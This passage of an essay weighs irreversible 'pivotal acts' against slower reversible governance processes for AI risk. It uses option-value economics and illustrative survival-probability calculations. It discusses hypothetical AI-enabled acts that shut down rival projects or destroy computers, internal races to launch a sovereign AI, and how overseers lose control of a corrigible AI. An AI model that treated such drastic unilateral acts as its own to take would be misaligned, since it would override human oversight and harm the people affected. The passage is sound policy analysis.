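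| Measure | Who could reverse it | Whom it restrained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | OpenAI, which ended both | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Any company that stopped following it | Six companies, without legal force |
| US–China dialogue | Either government | No developer |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress, after passing it | Developers under American law, if Congress passed it |

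None of these measures bound every developer. All of them were reversible, so trying them risked little, but the companies' pauses were easiest to reverse in the dangerous direction. If its pause was unnecessary, OpenAI lost a few weeks of work. But it could restart training without asking METR, the government or its competitors, and nobody else had the authority to stop it if it restarted too early.

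Amodei's proposed regulator would supply some of that missing authority. Congress could also amend the law if it proved too strict, so the law would meet the conditions for a recoverable process better than a company's promise does. The law would not bind a company in China that trained its models there, so ending the danger this way would require a similar law in China and a way for each country to check that the other was enforcing its law.

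## Comparing one irreversible act with a slower process

The United States and China might need ten years to agree on laws that restrain every AI developer and learn to enforce them. If somebody builds a lethal AI in the fifth year, nobody can undo that either. Overseers who refuse to order an irreversible act because they might be wrong still risk an irreversible outcome, so they need some way to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting.

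Climate policy poses a similar problem. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that a government that acts on global warming now may spend money it can never recover, while one that waits for better science may let irreversible warming continue. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but each month without the operation also carries a small risk, and these risks add up. Postponing makes sense if a better surgeon may become available soon.

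### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) explain why it can be worth putting off an irreversible decision. Both concern damage to the natural environment. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who leave the forest standing can still build the road later, but once they build it they cannot get the old forest back. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, called option value. Henry proved that planners who ignore this value and only compare average costs and benefits will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no dislike of risk.

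Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. In simplified form,

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A is the value of acting, B is the value of not acting, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average value when people learn the facts before choosing the better option, and the second is the value when they must choose beforehand by comparing averages. The first term is never smaller than the second, because people who know the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

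Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pivotal act has a 0.8 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.2 probability of losing 400. Its expected value is 80 − 80 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Now suppose that the overseers can wait until they know which case they are in. They will then act only in the good case, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average, so the option value of waiting is 80.

That calculation treats the wait as safe. Let h be the chance that somebody else's AI causes a disaster during the wait, also at a cost of 400. Waiting is then worth

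80(1 − h) − 400h = 80 − 480h

Waiting is better than acting at once as long as h is below one sixth, or about 17%. If h is 10%, waiting is worth 32. If h is 20%, it is worth −16, so the overseers would do better to act immediately.

If the overseers learn nothing while they wait, they don't gain the 80. They face the same gamble, worth 0, after risking a disaster for no benefit, so waiting is worth −400h. Fisher states that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. If the overseers' investigation instead gives the right answer 80% of the time, following its verdict is worth 48, and waiting is worthwhile only if h is below about 11%. If it is right 60% of the time, the limit falls below 4%.

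People seem to follow this logic in simple cases. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects making investment decisions kept their choices more flexible when they expected more information. But option value isn't always the most important part of a decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the trees. For a pivotal act, the corresponding questions are how likely the act is to go wrong and how dangerous it is to wait.

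### What overseers could learn by waiting

Time helps with some kinds of uncertainty much more than others. Overseers who don't know whether a rival is months or years from building a lethal AI may well find out by inspecting its laboratories or testing its latest model. They are less likely to find out how a nuclear-armed government would react to losing its data centres, or whether deleting uploaded people is murder.

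*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives a second reason to delay, because the action itself may improve. The overseers might use the time to build an off switch or win over a hostile government. But the post also warns that people who delay can miss their chance to act.

Repeated confirmations and independent reviews are worth doing before an irreversible act only if they prevent more danger than builds up while the overseers carry them out. Suppose an act has a 20% chance of disaster today, and waiting a year carries a 3% risk. The overseers gain by waiting only if they can get the act's risk below about 17.5%, since 0.97 × 0.825 is about 0.80, the chance of avoiding disaster by acting today. If the year carries a 10% risk, they have to get the act's risk below about 11%.

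Bostrom found that the longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace. If it improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting mostly adds danger. He expects the fastest safety progress just after developers have a finished system to study, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before they deploy it widely. He also shows that when tests can reveal a system's risk, developers should choose a policy, such as launching if the tests go well and otherwise continuing to work, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

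Bostrom's conclusions about how much risk to accept don't apply to pivotal acts. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend their remaining lives from about 40 years to about 1,400. On those assumptions, launching at once gives people longer lives on average than never launching, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Somebody who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk. Many pivotal acts are also meant to delay superintelligence, and on Bostrom's assumptions that delay would lead to more deaths.

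Overseers may also learn more by moving in small steps than by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that can learn about a new technology's dangers over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. Their model is about adoption across an economy, but the result favours a process in which people can adjust later steps as they learn.

### Comparing the chances of survival

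A second calculation puts the act and the process side by side. Let q be the chance that the act ends in an irreversible disaster. The process takes T years, and h is now the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe while the acute risk period lasts. Even if everyone survives that long, there is a chance f that the finished arrangement fails. The act gives people a better chance of survival only if

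1 − q > (1 − h)^T × (1 − f)

Suppose the process takes ten years and has a 5% chance of failing at the end. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster is 70% (0.97¹⁰ × 0.95), so the act is better only if its risk of disaster is below 30%. At 1% a year, the chance is 86%, and the act's risk has to be below 14%.

The table gives this break-even risk for several hazard rates and lengths of process, keeping f at 5%. All the inputs are illustrative.

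| Hazard rate per year | Process takes 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 3% | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| 10% | 44% | 67% | 88% |

Overseers can therefore have good reason to order an act that nobody can undo. Prevention is then their only protection, but it only has to make the act safer than a dangerous alternative. If a careful group could get q down to 5%, the act would give people a better chance than any process in the table. But that 5% would have to cover every source of disaster, including an AI that is only nearly corrigible, a government that responds with missiles, and the group's own mistakes.

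### Which numbers Yudkowsky and Critch would dispute

Yudkowsky would put the hazard rate far above 10% once AGI is possible. Critch quotes him in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* imagining Facebook's AI laboratory destroying the world within six months, or an open-source group doing it within a year if somebody stops Facebook. At a hazard rate of 50% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is about one in a thousand. An act with a 99% chance of disaster would then offer a better chance of survival than a ten-year process.

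The act is still unattractive, because Yudkowsky also thinks that any AI strong enough to carry it out would be dangerous, so he would put q very high as well. When both routes are almost hopeless, looking for a way to lower h makes more sense than choosing the slightly less hopeless route. MIRI's campaign for a worldwide halt is an attempt to do this.

The hazard rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 10% in the tenth year. People then have an 86% chance of surviving the first five years, but if they do, they face about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe during the next five. The early years are a relatively safe time to learn, and overseers who don't use them to learn will face a much harder choice later.

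Critch would probably dispute the assumption that h stays high while governments see what AI can do and begin to regulate it. He would also object that the left side of the inequality treats the act as available today. A company needs time to build the AI and prepare the act, and he expects its plans to frighten competitors into racing. If the preparation takes two years and the fear raises the hazard rate from 3% to 5% during that time, the chance of getting as far as the act is 0.95², or about 90%. The act's break-even risk against a ten-year process at 3% then falls from 30% to 22%. Critch would probably also put q higher, because he thinks a team that expects an attack will do something rash.

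Yudkowsky could reply that f is much too low. If nobody can say how Critch's immune system would watch the world's computers or deal with countries that refuse to join, people might survive the ten years and then find that the system doesn't stop anything.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and an error in either direction can lead overseers to choose the riskier option. Suppose the true hazard rate is 1% but the overseers believe it is 10%. They would accept an act with a 50% chance of disaster, although a ten-year process would have given people an 86% chance of survival. If the true rate is 10% but they believe it is 1%, they would reject an act with a 20% chance of disaster and choose a process that gives people only a 33% chance of survival.

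### What the chance of survival leaves out

The calculation counts every world in which people survive as an equal success, even one in which five people rule forever. Suppose that half of all successful acts lead to that kind of lock-in, and that the overseers value such a world at 0.5 and a free one at 1. An act with a 10% risk of disaster is then worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. The ten-year process at a 3% hazard rate is worth slightly more, 0.70, assuming it leaves people free, even though people are much more likely to survive the act.

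Legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept an arrangement, is harder to quantify. Destroying people's computers without their consent wrongs them even if it saves their lives. They may also try to reverse the act, and the overseers would then need more force to keep the danger from returning. A slower process can also lack legitimacy if a few powerful states impose it on everyone else, but it gives the others more opportunities to object before it is complete.

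The simple model also assumes that an act either succeeds or ends in disaster. An act might instead fail and leave people alive in a more hostile world. Suppose an act has a 60% chance of success, a 15% chance of disaster and a 25% chance of failing without disaster, after which governments fall back on the ten-year process. If the failed act has made them so suspicious of each other that the hazard rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the overall chance of survival is about 73%. The simple model gives 85%, because it counts only the 15% chance of disaster. If a failed act led straight to nuclear war, the overseers would have to include that in q.

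However, a process doesn't have to be fast if its first steps lower the hazard rate for the remaining years. If an enforceable pause cut the rate from 3% to 1% but made the process take twenty years instead of ten, the chance of survival would rise from 70% to 78%.

A pause could also raise the hazard rate. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which pausing, or campaigning for a pause, might do harm. Work might continue secretly in less cooperative countries, or move into military programmes exempt from the pause. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they need it. Governments might build strong controls to enforce the pause, and push the world towards totalitarianism. He thinks a leader in AI development that uses part of its lead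 to take extra precautions avoids many of these problems, but such a pause lasts only until a competitor catches up.

### How little time an act might buy

Even an act that stops every rival may give its overseers less time than they expect. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how the people in charge could start a race among themselves.

The post makes very generous assumptions. A group of people improve their own intelligence in stages, giving each new treatment to only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that permanently removes the threat from other AI projects and uploads the group, so they have unlimited time to think. The AI also keeps them calm and sane. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI, or to take away the votes of members whom a treatment has harmed. They already have a popular design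 for the sovereign and plan to study it at length before deciding.

Then the members who received the latest treatment realise that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes, and the sovereign will not protect what only these members care about. The changed members can avoid this by persuading the group to launch before anyone notices. They are the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive, and they can truthfully warn that delay is dangerous because the next treatment might change somebody's values even more. They know the design may have an undiscovered flaw, but may consider that a smaller risk than losing control.

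Flaws of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. The post's example is a well-known proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want after reflection. One version gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and this went unnoticed for years. The skill needed to build an AI that pursues a chosen goal may not help anyone judge whether the goal is good, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may be poor at predicting how the project will affect society.

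In a second example, which doesn't involve uploads, a limited AI will launch a sovereign only if two-thirds of the public approve. One design has enough support now, but its majority is shrinking every year as opinion changes. Its supporters therefore have a reason to vote now, even if they would prefer to study the design for longer.

These stories show that such a race is possible but not how likely it is. People might admit that their values have changed, or accept that they will lose a future vote, as voters in democracies often do. The overseers could also ban launching any sovereign for fifty years. But if they control a corrigible AI, they can order it to lift the ban, so the ban works only while they all want to keep it or somebody outside the group can enforce it.

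Internal races also change the survival comparison. Suppose people still need ten years of research after a successful act, with a chance g each year that an internal struggle leads to catastrophe and the same chance f of failure at the end. The factor 1 − f then appears on both sides and cancels, so the act is better only if

1 − q > ((1 − h) / (1 − g))^T

If the hazard rate is 3% a year before the act and there is no internal danger after it, the act's break-even risk is 26%. With an internal danger of 1% a year, this falls to about 18%. If the internal danger is also 3% a year, the act has replaced one danger with another of the same size, so it isn't worth any risk.

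### Starting the process and keeping the act in reserve

People who begin a slow process can still switch to a drastic act later, but after an irreversible act they may not be able to go back. Arrow, Fisher and Henry described this asymmetry, which can make a mixed strategy better than committing to either route.

Suppose the overseers think the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and the act has a 30% chance of disaster. If they act now, people have a 70% chance of survival. If they commit to the ten-year process, the chance is about 60%, the average of 86% and 33%. But suppose they can start the process and learn the true hazard rate during the first year. If they then continue when the rate is 1% and act when it is 10%, the chance of survival rises to about 74%.

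Two things could easily remove the mixed strategy's narrow advantage. Critch's objection to planning an act also applies to keeping one in reserve, since competitors will fear an AI that is ready to shut them down. If that fear adds about a 6% chance of disaster in the first year, the advantage is gone. The overseers may also lose the ability to act, perhaps because a rival catches up or hides its data centres. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 70% chance that the act will still be possible after a year.

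Overseers also have to learn the hazard rate, and surviving one year is only weak evidence about it. People would survive the year 99% of the time at the lower rate and 90% of the time at the higher one, so overseers who began with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 48%. They would learn much more by inspecting rival laboratories, but they would need the cooperation of the rivals or their governments.
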